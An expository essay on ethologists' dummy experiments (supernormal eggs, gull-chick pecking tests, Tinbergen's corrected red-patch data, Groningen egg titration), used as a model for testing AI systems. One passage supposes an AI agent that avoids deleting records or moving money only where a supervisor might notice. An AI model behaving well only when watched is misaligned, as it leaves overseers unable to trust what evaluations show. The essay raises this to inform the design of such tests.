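# Dummy experiments in animal behaviour and their use as a model for testing AI systems

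## What a dummy experiment is and why natural choices hide preferences

In a dummy experiment, a researcher gives an animal an artificial object in place of a natural one and records what the animal does with it. The dummy might be a painted wooden egg, a cardboard hawk or a crude fish with a red belly. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour in natural conditions, took up the method in earnest in the 1930s. They used it to find out which features of a parent, a rival or an egg an animal responds to, and what it would choose if it had more options than nature provides.

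Some shorebirds prefer dummy eggs to eggs like their own. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with darker brown spots, which are hard to see on open sand or shingle. In 1937 the German zoologist Otto Koehler and his co-worker Zagarus offered plovers a choice between eggs of this kind and dummies with black spots on a clear white background, and the plovers preferred the dummies. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen described giving oystercatchers a choice between an egg of their own normal size, one the size of a herring gull's, and one about twice as long as the gull's. They chose the largest most of the time, though an oystercatcher could never lay an egg that size and can hardly straddle it. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

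Neither bird benefits from this. Passing crows can presumably see a white egg with black spots easily, and a bird that tries to brood a giant wooden egg lets its own eggs go cold.

Ethologists call the span of sizes, colours or other values that an animal meets in its ordinary life the *natural range*. For an oystercatcher judging eggs by length, it covers only a few millimetres either side of the average. A *sign stimulus* is the feature of an object that sets off a particular response, such as the red patch on a herring gull's bill, which makes its chicks peck. Often one or two features produce nearly all of the response. According to *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948), gulls and many other birds that nest on the ground will try to incubate all sorts of objects that are not eggs, provided they are rounded, and size and colour can vary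 "within very wide limits". A dummy that draws a stronger response than the natural object does is a *supernormal stimulus*. The black and white plover egg and the oystercatcher's giant egg are both examples.

A *latent preference* is a preference for something the chooser has never encountered, so it can't show until someone offers that thing. Plovers preferred a white egg with black spots when Koehler and Zagarus offered them one. No plover had been able to choose such an egg before, so the preference had never affected their behaviour.

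Latent preferences can be against an option as well as for it. In the tests that Tinbergen reviewed, herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well but threw every red object out of the nest, which he could not explain. When he offered a wooden egg of normal size and shape but of an intense red, the bird repeatedly started to sit on it, then broke off to peck at it. The shape prompted the sitting and the colour prompted the pecking. Nobody could have predicted the pecking from a gull's behaviour towards its own eggs, or even towards the blue and yellow dummies.

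### Why natural choices are not enough

Without dummies, putting natural eggs of different sizes side by side and noting which one a bird chooses may not reveal its preference, because quite different preferences can produce exactly the same choices as long as all the eggs are natural.

In an imaginary shorebird species, the normal, full-sized egg is 44 mm long. Young or underfed females lay shorter eggs, down to 36 mm, and no female lays one longer than 44 mm. A bird of this species might follow either of two rules when choosing between eggs. Under the normal-size rule, it takes the egg closest to 44 mm. Under the largest-egg rule, it takes the longest egg. The sizes in the table are illustrative.

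| Eggs on offer | Choice under the normal-size rule | Choice under the largest-egg rule |
|---|---|---|
| 36 mm and 39 mm | 39 mm | 39 mm |
| 38 mm and 42 mm | 42 mm | 42 mm |
| 41 mm and 44 mm | 44 mm | 44 mm |
| 44 mm and a 66 mm dummy | 44 mm | 66 mm |

An observer could repeat the first three rows any number of times, with any pair of natural eggs, and still not learn which rule the bird follows. The rules predict different choices only in the last row, which includes an egg that no bird of the species lays.

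The point holds for more than these two rules. Suppose that the bird's preference for an egg of size *s* has strength *v*(*s*), and that in a choice test (a test in which the experimenter offers two or more options at once and records the one taken) the bird takes the egg with the higher *v*. A test with two eggs then shows only which one has the higher *v*. If *v* rises from the smallest natural egg to the largest, the bird takes the larger egg in every test with natural eggs. These tests can't show whether *v* drops at once, levels off or keeps climbing beyond the largest natural egg, because infinitely many curves rise across the natural range and all of them fit the results equally well.

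Natural selection also acts only on how animals behave in the situations they meet. If a plover that prefers bolder spots and one that prefers ordinary spots behave alike towards every egg they come across, they leave the same number of chicks, and selection doesn't remove the unusual preference. This is a reason to expect latent preferences to be fairly common, though we can't use it to predict the direction of any particular one.

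The argument depends on where the favourite size lies. If the normal egg had been 40 mm, in the middle of a range from 36 to 44 mm, the two rules would predict different choices between natural eggs of 40 mm and 44 mm, and an observer could in principle tell the rules apart without a dummy. In practice the bird might not notice a 4 mm difference, or might not care much about it, and its choices would then look random under either rule. A dummy well outside the natural range helps here too, because it makes the difference large enough to matter.

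A test with one dummy rarely settles which egg size a bird prefers. Suppose the bird has a favourite size and takes whichever egg is nearer to it. If it takes the 66 mm dummy over the 44 mm egg, its favourite is above the 55 mm midpoint, but could be 60 mm or 160 mm. If it takes the 44 mm egg, its favourite is below 55 mm. The normal-size rule predicts this choice, but a bird that likes 50 mm eggs best would make it too, so turning down a giant egg doesn't show that a bird prefers normal ones. To find the favourite, the experimenter has to offer a graded series of dummies, 46 mm, 48 mm, 50 mm and so on, and record how strongly the bird responds to each. The resulting curve, which shows how strongly an animal responds as one feature varies, is a *response gradient*.

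Besides their limited range, natural objects have features that occur together, so an observer never sees one vary without the others. An adult European robin has both a red breast and a robin's shape, and either might be what provokes a rival to attack it. Tinbergen cites the English ornithologist David Lack, who tested the two separately. Robins holding a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a spotted brown breast, even though the stuffed bird looks far more like a robin to a human.

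Male sticklebacks, which are small freshwater fish, turn red underneath in the breeding season. Leiner found that females still followed males under red light, where the red belly cannot stand out, and wrongly concluded that the colour had no function. Tinbergen replied that the effects of the various stimuli and the animal's own readiness to act add up, and that the animal responds once the total passes a threshold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the threshold is 10, and that a female's readiness contributes 6, the male's zigzag dance 5 and his red belly 3. The total is 14 with the red and 11 without it, so she follows him either way. If a less eager female's readiness contributes only 4, the totals are 12 and 9, so she follows only if she can see the red. Leiner's females were driven so strongly by other factors that the effect of the red could not show.

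Tinbergen had watched a one-legged herring gull get by in the wild for several years, and he compared Leiner's reasoning to concluding from such a bird that gulls don't need two legs. He drew two rules from the case. First, an experimenter must compare the animal's responses to two situations, using dummies that differ only in the feature under test. Second, if the animal responds to everything, the experimenter must weaken the other stimuli or pick a less motivated animal until that feature can make a difference.

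### Where the method comes from

The best-known early experiment, published by Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz in 1938, concerns the greylag goose, which nests on the ground and sometimes finds an egg outside the nest. The goose fixes her eyes on the egg, stretches her neck out over it, and pulls it back with the underside of her bill, making small sideways movements to keep it from rolling away. If the experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, she keeps drawing her head back to the nest, but the sideways movements stop. Tinbergen and Lorenz concluded that the sight of an egg sets off the pull, which then continues to the end by itself, while the steering depends on continuing contact with the egg.

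Because a response like this is easy to recognise and starts on cue, an experimenter can put different objects outside the nest and see which ones the goose retrieves. According to the textbook summary *summary classic ethology*, Lorenz found that a gigantic egg also set off the retrieval. This is a weaker finding than the oystercatcher result because it shows only that the goose accepts the giant egg. Showing that the goose prefers it to its own egg would require a choice test or some measure of the strength of the response.

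Tinbergen set out the programme in English in the 1948 paper, which grew out of a 1946 talk to American ornithologists in Omaha. He was answering A. L. Rand, who doubted that anyone had clearly shown that social releasers exist. Social releasers are structures or movements whose function is to set off a response in another member of the species. Half of the paper reviews the experiments on fish, lizards, birds, cuttlefish and insects, and the other half explains how to run such experiments without fooling oneself. "An experiment as such is never 'wrong'," Tinbergen wrote; the error lies in the conclusion someone draws from it.

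One piece of his advice looks odd given the giant egg. He told experimenters to compare the better of two dummies with "the optimal situation", meaning the live animal, and to keep looking for what the dummy lacks as long as the live animal draws the stronger response. This is sensible for discovering which features of a real stickleback matter. But it treats the natural object as the strongest possible stimulus, and an experimenter who stops when the dummy does as well as the real thing will never find a dummy that does better. *The Study of Instinct*, published three years later, had a heading for "supernormal" sign stimuli, which included the oystercatcher's egg.

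Tinbergen's *The Study of Instinct* did most to spread the method. It grew out of six lectures at Columbia University in 1947 and was "basically" about methodology, according to the medical bibliography of Garrison, Morton and Norman (*Tinbergen, Nikolaas*). It was meant to introduce English readers to a literature that was mostly in German (Plunkett Lake Press, *The Study of Instinct*). The book appeared soon after Tinbergen moved to Oxford in 1949, but it drew on older research, including his Dutch work on gulls and sticklebacks (Beale 2008, *Tinbergian Practice, themes and variations*). Others continued the work, especially with eggs. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling (University of Groningen, *Baerends' eggs*).

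Tinbergen's explanation of his results has not fully lasted. He proposed an inborn "releasing mechanism" for each response, and the 1951 book compared instinct to a hydraulic system, with pressure building up behind a valve. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) describes how critics objected to the assumption of innateness and found the mechanism physiologically implausible, and how Tinbergen largely conceded. The animals' choices do not depend on this explanation. An oystercatcher that goes to the giant egg prefers it in that test, whatever happens in its nervous system.

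Another worry came from within Tinbergen's group, which Beale describes as committed to studying natural behaviour and wary of experiments that might distort it. A giant wooden egg is a highly unnatural object for a bird to meet. The experimenters could at least keep everything else natural by testing a wild bird at its own nest in the breeding season and adding only one strange object. Even then, the bird's choice might not reflect the preference that governs its ordinary behaviour, and a single striking result cannot show whether it does.

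### The question for AI systems

People who test AI systems face a version of the plover problem, because they see a system choose only among the options that they or its users give it. Suppose that an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, has passed up every opportunity to delete records or move money without permission. It may avoid irreversible harm in general, or only where a supervisor might notice. An unsupervised chance to do irreversible harm would distinguish the two, but a tester cannot safely give the agent one. Koehler and Zagarus could offer a plover the egg that would reveal its preference and risk, at worst, a spoiled clutch. An AI tester needs a harmless stand-in that draws the same choice as the real opportunity would. Ethologists have spent most of a century learning how to build stand-ins and when to distrust them, and the question is how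 much of what they learned applies to AI systems.

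## Choosing a response and building the models

A newly hatched herring gull gets food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. The chick pecks at the patch or the tip, and the parent brings up half-digested food. Ethologists have tested this peck with dummies since the 1930s. The mistakes in the early work are unusually easy to study because later researchers repeated much of it, and one went back to the original data sheets.

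Pecking is a more useful response to measure than the greylag goose's egg-rolling, which either happens or doesn't. A chick may peck a cardboard head forty times in a minute or not at all, so the experimenter gets a count from each short trial and can tell a good dummy from a slightly better one. Chicks also start pecking within hours of hatching. An experimenter can hatch eggs in an incubator and test chicks that have never seen a gull and can't have learned their preferences from their parents. The chicks don't go hungry during the tests. According to *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), a Cardiff University thesis on a close relative of the herring gull, new hatchlings carry about four days' worth of yolk.

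But the number of pecks depends on more than the dummy. A chick that has just eaten pecks less, a sleepy one may not peck at all, and a day-old chick has better control of its movements than one that hatched an hour ago. The response also weakens with repetition, so the third dummy a chick sees tends to get fewer pecks than it would have if shown first. Ethologists call this *habituation*, and it is a problem throughout these experiments.

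### Cardboard heads and the standard

In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe published a test with two stuffed herring gull heads. One had its natural bill, and on the other he had painted the red patch yellow to match the rest of the bill. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second. Tinbergen thought this proved "beyond doubt" that the patch prompts pecking, but he saw that another colour might work as well as red. The patch might also guide the peck, which an experimenter could check by moving it to the base of the bill.

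Those questions require a set of heads that each differ in one feature, and matching real heads are hard to get. Ross-Smith had only three when she tested whether chicks respond to the ultraviolet light that the patch reflects. On the first day the chicks pecked more at both altered heads, the one with more ultraviolet and the one with less. On the second day they did not, and she suspected the heads had deteriorated in between.

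Flat cardboard solves the supply problem, because an experimenter can cut the same outline repeatedly and paint every copy alike except for one feature. The American zoologist Jack Hailman used it in June 1959 in a colony of laughing gulls in North Carolina. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* describes his procedure. Hailman made three sets of five heads. Each set had the same *standard*, a plain profile of an adult's head, and four heads that differed from it in some way. He took each chick from its nest, showed it the heads of one set in random order, and then returned it. He held each head in front of the chick for one minute, moving it slightly, and counted the pecks.

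| Head | Pecks per minute | Standard in the same set | Score with the standard at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill with part of the head | 7.4 | 19.2 | 39 |
| Bill without a head | 7.1 | 19.2 | 37 |
| Head without a bill | 1.1 | 19.2 | 6 |
| Long, thin bill | 20.7 | 26.8 | 77 |
| Rounded bill tip | 10.1 | 26.8 | 38 |
| Detailed laughing gull head | 23.3 | 15.2 | 153 |
| Herring gull head | 5.9 | 15.2 | 39 |

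The third column shows why the standard is necessary. The same cardboard head drew 19.2 pecks a minute in one set, 26.8 in another and 15.2 in the last, because each set went to a different group of nine or ten chicks, and some groups pecked more readily than others. Expressing each count as a percentage of the standard's count in the same set removes most of the difference between groups. The rounded bill drew more raw pecks than the bill with part of a head, 10.1 against 7.4, but the two are level on the percentage scale.

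With so few chicks, only the large gaps are reliable. The detailed head scored 153 and the long, thin bill scored 77, but neither differs significantly from the standard's 100. The long, thin bill also breaks the rule of changing one feature at a time, because it differs from the standard in both length and thickness. Hailman included it because herring gull chicks had responded strongly to a bill of that kind.

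Another head in the third set, with white "food" in its bill, drew only 1.9 pecks a minute. Hailman saw that the chicks were frightened. They often turned away and tried to hide in a corner of the box. A low count can result from indifference or fear, so someone has to watch the animals to tell which.

Hailman also stopped testing seven chicks that had ignored the first three heads, and discarded the records of two others that had behaved in much the same way. Excluding unresponsive chicks is reasonable when the heads are shown in random order and the rule for exclusion doesn't depend on which head a chick might have preferred. Dropping chicks after seeing which head they favoured would bias the results.

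### The red rod

Tinbergen and his co-worker A. C. Perdeck published the main study of herring gull chicks in 1950. They showed newly hatched chicks a series of dummy heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. According to Hailman's summary, neither the shape of the head nor its presence affected how much herring gull chicks pecked, but a long, thin bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin, red rod with a pointed end and three white bands near the tip. The rod is called a supernormal stimulus because chicks pecked it more than a model of their parent's head.

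Tinbergen and Perdeck explained the chicks' preference for the rod by the angle from which a chick first sees its parent. A hatchling crouching in the nest looks up at the bill from below, so the bill looks narrow and the patch looks like a thin red streak. If chicks hatch ready to peck at something long, thin and red, a rod that exaggerates all three qualities should attract them more than a head in profile. Tinbergen and Perdeck attributed the effect of the white bands to contrast.

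Ross-Smith noticed that nobody seemed to have tested this explanation, and that its proposers had not assessed the rod's effect statistically. She showed 31 incubator-hatched lesser black-backed gulls, about a day old on average, three dummies for 30 seconds each. The dummies were a flat card head in profile, a flat card head showing the underside of the bill, and a red rod 3 mm thick with white bands. She made six versions of each, so that the result would not depend on the peculiarities of a single dummy, and rolled a die to set the order. If the viewing angle mattered, the underside should have drawn more pecks than the profile but fewer than the rod.

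The underside view didn't draw more pecks than the profile. The rod drew 21.7 pecks, the profile 17.1 and the underside 16.2, and the difference between the two heads was small enough to be chance. So the rod's effect is real in this species, but the results mostly went against the explanation for it. Chicks did aim better at the underside view, missing the patch with 11% of their pecks against 19% for the profile, which supports the explanation a little.

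Other evidence also counts against the viewing-angle explanation. Laughing gulls and black-headed gulls have no patch, yet Ross-Smith lists both among the species whose chicks peck hardest at exaggerated dummies, although Hailman's laughing gulls did not favour the long, thin bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck meant their explanation to cover only a chick's first meal, but the preference persisted in older chicks in their own observations and grew with age in Ross-Smith's.

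She then tested the rod's features individually. Two groups of 22 chicks each saw six dummies. In the first series she added one of the rod's four features to an ordinary card head, and in the second she added three.

| Feature | Pecks in 30 seconds when she added only this feature | Pecks in 30 seconds when she left only this feature out |
|---|---|---|
| White bands | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
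| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Ordinary head, same series* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Rod, same series* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The white bands matter most. Adding them raised the count by nearly 7 pecks, and leaving them out lowered it more than any other omission did. Red had the second-largest effect. Thinness alone had no measurable effect, which is a problem for an explanation based on how narrow the bill looks from below. In the first series, the four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's lead of 10.5. Tinbergen described the same kind of addition in sticklebacks, but it doesn't hold for all dummies. In Hailman's first set, the bill alone drew 7.1 pecks and the head alone 1.1, but the two together drew 19.2.

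The second series is harder to interpret, because the ordinary head drew almost twice as many pecks as it had in the first, and the rod's lead over it was no longer statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks pecked more at everything because five of the six dummies had most of the rod's features. There may also be a limit to how fast a chick will peck, since no dummy in either series drew much more than 22 pecks. With the ordinary head as the standard, the rod scores 201 in the first series and 109 in the second. Scores from different series are therefore comparable only if chicks respond to the standard in the same way whichever other dummies they meet, and only if the counts stay below any such limit.

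Chicks may not take the rod for a parent. Conover and Miller reported in 1981 that chicks gave peeping calls to models that looked like real heads but were fairly quiet in front of rods, even though they pecked the rods vigorously. They concluded that the chicks saw a rod as food. Ross-Smith also leans towards this explanation, because young lesser black-backed gulls eat reddish, segmented worms, which are thin and look banded. She couldn't rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built. If the food explanation is right, the peck count combines begging with feeding, and a higher count for the rod doesn't show that chicks would prefer a parent with a bill like that. A second measure, such as the calls, can separate begging from feeding.

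### The black patch

Tinbergen's best-known test with cardboard heads concerned the colour of the patch, though he also varied its position on the yellow bills. In the data he published in Dutch in 1948, chicks pecked most at the black patch, but textbooks often cite the result as proof that chicks prefer red.

He blamed an error in his own procedure. He had shown the head with the red patch more often than any other, and he thought this had reduced the chicks' response to it. Suppose, for example, that a chick pecks a red patch 20 times at the first showing and a fifth fewer times at each later one. Over five showings the counts are 20, 16, 13, 10 and 8, an average of about 13. If the chick sees a black patch once and pecks it 16 times, black has the higher average, although the chick would have pecked red more if it had seen each patch once.

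According to a news account reproduced in the photo journal *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, Tinbergen ran a smaller test instead of repeating the whole experiment with equal showings. He showed chicks only red and black, equally often, and found that they preferred red. He used the result to calculate a correction factor and applied it to the original data, which lowered the scores of the other colours relative to red.

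The invented numbers show roughly how such a factor works. In a small, fair test red gets 20 pecks and black 16, a ratio of 1.25. In the main data red got 13.4 and black 16, a ratio of 0.84. Multiplying every colour except red by 0.84/1.25, or 0.67, brings black down to 10.7 and restores the ratio of 1.25. This is a defensible estimate, as long as readers know about the correction. But the corrected comparison between red and black comes entirely from the small test, because the factor is chosen to make the main data agree with it. The comparisons between red and the remaining colours assume that the main test understated red by the same factor against all of them.

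At first Tinbergen explained the correction. By *The Study of Instinct* in 1951 and *The Herring Gull's World* in 1953, he had stopped mentioning it and presented the corrected figures as if they were the raw ones. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, worked this out from material that Tinbergen had left behind when he moved to Oxford. Machteld, a former doctoral student of ten Cate's who has blogged about the episode, recalls that it included the data sheets and the models themselves. Ten Cate describes a series of publications that drifted further from the data in small steps.

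His essay connects the drift to expectancy bias, the tendency to find what one expects. Tinbergen looked for an error because he expected red, not black, based on Goethe's earlier results with stuffed heads. He was right that there was an error. But if he had shown the black patch too often instead, habituation would have increased red's lead, the result would have looked fine, and he would have had no reason to check. Experimenters who examine their procedure only after a surprising result will miss mistakes that favour their hypothesis.

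Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions in *Tinbergen revisited*, using replicas of the original models. In the first experiment they copied Tinbergen's unequal showings. Red was not the most preferred colour, and interest in the red patch fell disproportionately, as Tinbergen had supposed. In the second they showed every head equally often, as Tinbergen had later claimed to have done. Red was then the most preferred colour, and the other heads kept the same order as before.

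So his conclusion was correct, but the published evidence for it was weaker than his readers could have known. The blog post *Gulled?* (Acronym Required, 2009) raises the question of whether this is more than a footnote to a landmark study. It is much more than that for anyone designing a test, because a researcher who followed the 1948 procedure exactly would have got black as the result, and the later books gave no hint of why.

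This error is easy to make with a standard dummy. If an experimenter shows the standard next to every other dummy, chicks see it far more often than any other, which lowers the score that all the others depend on. Hailman avoided this by showing each head, including the standard, once per chick.

### Colour and brightness

Two paints that differ in colour nearly always differ in brightness as well, so a preference for one patch over another could be a preference for either quality. Delius and Thompson varied the two separately in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* (1970). They put a chick in a grey arena with two panels lit from behind, one red and one green, and recorded which panel it approached. Each colour was shown at four levels of brightness.

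The brightness of the red made almost no difference to the chicks' choices, but the brightness of the green made a great deal. In one experiment, chicks chose the brightest green over red in 50% of trials, the next brightest in 35%, the third in 8% and the dimmest in 48%. An experimenter who used the third green would correctly record an overwhelming preference for red, while one who used the brightest would just as correctly record no preference.

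Delius and Thompson matched their red and green lights for brightness by the human eye, but measurements of gulls' eyes suggested that the red might have looked about two and a half times as bright as the green to the chicks. An experimenter can't judge by eye how bright a dummy looks to an animal, because the animal sees differently. Delius and Thompson measured approaches, not pecks, so their figures don't carry over directly to the patch experiments. Still, the chicks' preference for red seems reliable, since it barely depended on how bright the red was, but the order of preference among the other colours in any painted set is much less certain.

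The tests on Franklin's gull dealt with brightness in another way, and also with the experimenter's unintended influence. Someone moving a cardboard head by hand in front of a chick may unintentionally move the expected favourite a little more temptingly. In *The Response of Chicks of the Franklin's Gull to Parental Bill-Color*, Collias and Collias (1957) cut two bill-shaped holes in a panel, covered each with coloured cellophane and put a lamp behind them. A steady light hardly interested the chicks, so the researchers made it flash about 85 times a minute in place of movement. Each chick saw both bills at once, and the colours could swap sides between tests.

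Adult Franklin's gulls have red bills, and the incubator-hatched chicks pecked the red model bill 3,150 times and the green one 633 times. When the choice was between red and white, they pecked red 1,076 times and white 143 times. The chicks weren't simply choosing the brighter or the dimmer bill, because the white bill let through about twice as much light as the red, and the red about twice as much as the green. A preference for medium brightness probably doesn't explain the result either, because small shifts in the lamp's position changed the light through every bill by as much as a factor of two, and the chicks still preferred red.

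Showing two dummies together removes the problem of unequal exposure, since the chick always sees both. But chicks that peck more still contribute more to the total, and one chick made 575 of the 3,150 pecks at red. The two experimenters therefore compared each chick's counts for the two dummies, so that a chick that pecked a lot could not decide the result for the rest.

Not all chicks prefer red. Ross-Smith cites a report that Sandwich tern chicks, whose parents have black bills with yellow tips, prefer black.

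### Living parents and natural patches

A cardboard head can't feed a chick and has no mate, so presenting one to a chick can't show how parents respond to each other. *Families on the spot* (2009) describes an experiment on yellow-legged gulls in which researchers changed the size of the red patch on one living parent in each pair and watched the other parent. Partners of birds with enlarged patches put twice as much effort into feeding as those in the other groups, while partners of birds with reduced patches fed the chicks according to how much the chicks begged. The patch is evidently a signal between mates as well as between parent and chick.

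Altering living animals gives the experimenter less control than using models. If chicks in the families with enlarged patches had begged differently, the cause might have been the patch itself or the extra food from the other parent. Living animals also carry cues that the experimenter hasn't changed. Tinbergen reviewed two older studies that had different results for this reason. G. K. Noble glued a false black "moustache", the mark of a male, onto a female flicker (a North American woodpecker), and her mate attacked her until Noble took it off. In shell parakeets, the colour of the skin above the bill distinguishes the sexes, but repainting it fooled only strangers. A bird still recognised its repainted mate as soon as it heard the mate's voice.

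A researcher can also vary a dummy only within the natural range. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports a test in which the patch on a dummy head varied only as much as it does among real adults. Larger patches drew more pecks. The researchers had also moved young between nests, so that some chicks grew up with foster parents. Chicks reared by mothers with large patches pecked harder, which suggests that experience had already shaped the response. Ross-Smith also found that small patches drew fewer pecks, as did blurred ones, but medium and large patches did equally well.

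A test like this describes what happens in nature, because chicks meet parents with patches of those sizes. But like a test with natural eggs, it can't show how the response would change outside the natural range.

### What each choice can get wrong

Each decision in designing a dummy experiment introduces its own kind of error, and most of these errors produce signs the experimenter can look for.

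| Decision | A sound choice | What can go wrong | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response to measure | One that the animal repeats often enough to count | The response belongs to a different behaviour, such as feeding in place of begging | Behaviour that normally goes with it, such as calling, is missing |
| Which animals to test | Unfed, incubator-hatched chicks of known age | Hunger, sleepiness or learning drives the count | Counts for every dummy rise or fall together with age or recent feeding |
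| How to build the dummies | Change one feature at a time | A second feature, such as brightness, changes as well | The preference shifts when the experimenter varies the second feature alone |
| How to set the scale | Put the same standard in every set | The other dummies raise or lower the response to the standard | The best dummy's lead over the standard differs widely between sets |
| How often to show each dummy | Equally often, in random order | Chicks tire of the one that they see most | Its count falls from showing to showing, and its rank changes when showings are equal |
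| How to present the dummies | Keep the experimenter's hands away from them | The experimenter favours the expected winner | The difference shrinks when a mechanism replaces the hand |

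## Measuring the strength of a preference with pairs of eggs

An experimenter can measure a chick's response by counting its pecks, but an incubating gull rolls a stray egg into the nest only once per trial. If the experimenter puts two eggs outside the nest, the one the gull rolls in first shows which it prefers, but not by how much. Without knowing how strong the preference is, the experimenter can't tell whether colour or size matters more to the gull.

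Baerends, Kruijt, Drent and other colleagues at the University of Groningen developed a way to measure how strongly a gull prefers one egg to another. According to Ruwet (1999), *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, they studied herring gulls over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Baerends and Drent (1982), *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*, reported the findings on eggs, and Juan Delius summarised the gulls' behaviour in a 1984 review of the book.

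### Choices without a margin

In 1938 G. K. Noble and D. S. Lehrman tested egg preferences in a colony of more than 500 laughing gulls in New Jersey. *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* (Noble and Lehrman, 1940) describes how they replaced a bird's nest with two identical artificial nests, side by side. One held ordinary gull eggs and the other held eggs that differed in some way. Once the bird had chosen, they swapped the clutches and let it choose again, so that they would not mistake a habit of sitting on one side for a preference.

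The alternatives were eggs with blue, red or yellow spots, the smaller eggs of a clapper rail, and plaster eggs painted to look like the gulls' own. The gulls chose the normal eggs in all 20 tests. This doesn't rank the alternatives, because an egg that always loses gets the same score whether it is slightly or much less attractive than a normal egg.

Noble and Lehrman had to rank the colours by how long the birds hesitated. When they painted a whole clutch blue, two gulls sat on it after a short delay. When they painted a clutch red, the gull stayed away for the rest of the day but was sitting on the eggs the next morning. They concluded that red disturbed the birds most and blue much less, with yellow probably in between.

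Noble and Lehrman came close to measuring a margin in another test. Five gulls with normal eggs in their usual place ignored a second nest with eggs 30 to 45 cm away, so gulls evidently prefer the usual place for its own sake. Noble and Lehrman then put coloured eggs in the usual place and normal ones in the second nest, so that each gull had to choose between its usual place and normal-looking eggs. Only two birds sat on the coloured eggs without first trying the normal ones, although several others later returned to the usual place. But when the nests were 75 cm or more apart, only one bird in three paid any attention to the second nest.

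The distance between the nests can therefore offset the effect of the colour. An experimenter could gradually move the second nest outwards until the gull was equally likely to go to either, and the distance would then measure how much the gull minded the colour. Noble and Lehrman didn't do this, and distance would have been an awkward scale anyway, because a gull that fails to notice the second nest isn't choosing between the two.

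### Titrating one egg against another

The Groningen method measures the strength of a preference by the difference in size needed to offset it. Baerends and his colleagues put two dummies on the rim of a herring gull's nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. A gull tends to favour one side of the rim regardless of which dummy is there, so they measured this bias before anything else.

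Suppose an experimenter has a set of brown dummies that differ only in size, and a matching set in green. The gull prefers the left side of its nest. The experimenter leaves a brown dummy of normal size on the left and tries larger and larger brown ones on the right, until the gull takes the dummies on both sides equally often. The difference in size then measures how strongly this gull prefers the left side. The experimenter repeats the test with green dummies on the right. Adjusting one feature until an animal takes two options equally often, and using the result to measure something else, is called *titration*, after the way chemists measure the strength of a solution.

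The numbers in this table are invented. They show how often in ten trials the gull takes the dummy on the right.

| Size of the right-hand dummy | Brown on the right | Green on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the left-hand one | 0 | 4 |
| Half a step larger | 1 | 5 |
| 1 step larger | 2 | 6 |
| 1½ steps larger | 4 | 8 |
| 2 steps larger | 5 | 9 |
| 2½ steps larger | 6 | 10 |
| 3 steps larger | 8 | 10 |

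Two brown dummies tie when the right-hand one is two steps larger, so the preference for the left side is worth two size steps. A green dummy on the right ties with a brown one on the left when it is only half a step larger. Its size offsets half a step of the side preference, so the preference for green over brown must be worth the other one and a half.

Let *b* be the value of the favoured side and *g* the value of green over brown, both in size steps, and let *d* be how much larger the right-hand dummy is. In the brown test, the dummies tie when *d* = *b*, which gives *b* = 2. In the green test, they tie when *d* + *g* = *b*, which gives *g* = *b* − *d* = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

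The experimenter can check this by putting the green dummy on the left and brown ones on the right. The green dummy then has both the favoured side and the favoured colour, which together are worth 3.5 steps, so the gull should be indifferent when the brown dummy is 3.5 steps larger. If the gull is indifferent at five steps instead, one of the assumptions is wrong. For instance, the gull's bias may have changed between tests.

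Noble and Lehrman's method of swapping sides would measure this gull's colour preference badly. Suppose the gull always takes the dummy with the higher total, without the wavering in the table, and that the green and brown dummies are the same size. With green on the left, the totals are 3.5 for green and 0 for brown. With green on the right, they are 1.5 for green and 2 for brown. The gull takes the left-hand dummy both times, so it chooses green in half the tests. The experimenter would record no colour preference, although green is worth one and a half sizes to the gull. Testing a hundred such gulls would not help, even if half of them favoured the right.

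Ten trials per pair is also too few for a precise estimate. A gull that takes the right-hand dummy five times out of ten might really take it anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, a range that runs from one step to three in the brown column. A careful experimenter would therefore find the tie by fitting a curve to the whole column. The method needs only a chooser that takes one of two options and a feature that the experimenter can adjust in small steps, so researchers can also give paired choices to language models.

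### What the gulls preferred

The models in Baerends and Drent's tests ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg. A herring gull's egg is about 70 mm long, so the largest models were about 140 mm long, with eight times the volume. Across this range, the larger a model was, the more likely the gulls were to retrieve it. Models that were unusually broad or unusually long for their size did slightly worse than normally proportioned ones. Cylinders and prisms did worse still, but Delius remarked that their shape mattered less than one might expect, because the gulls would still roll them in and sit on them.

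The gulls preferred green backgrounds most, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. Brown came second even though it is close to the most common background colour of real herring gull eggs, and blue came fourth although herring gulls occasionally lay bluish eggs. The least preferred colours also made some gulls stop incubating. The gulls preferred dummies with dark speckles on a light background, and many small speckles to a few large ones.

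This ranking is compatible with the tests that Tinbergen reviewed, in which herring gulls rejected only red eggs. A gull that will sit on either a yellow egg or a blue one may still roll in the yellow one first, and a test of acceptance alone cannot detect this preference. Red did worst in both kinds of test, and red eggs also disturbed Noble and Lehrman's laughing gulls most.

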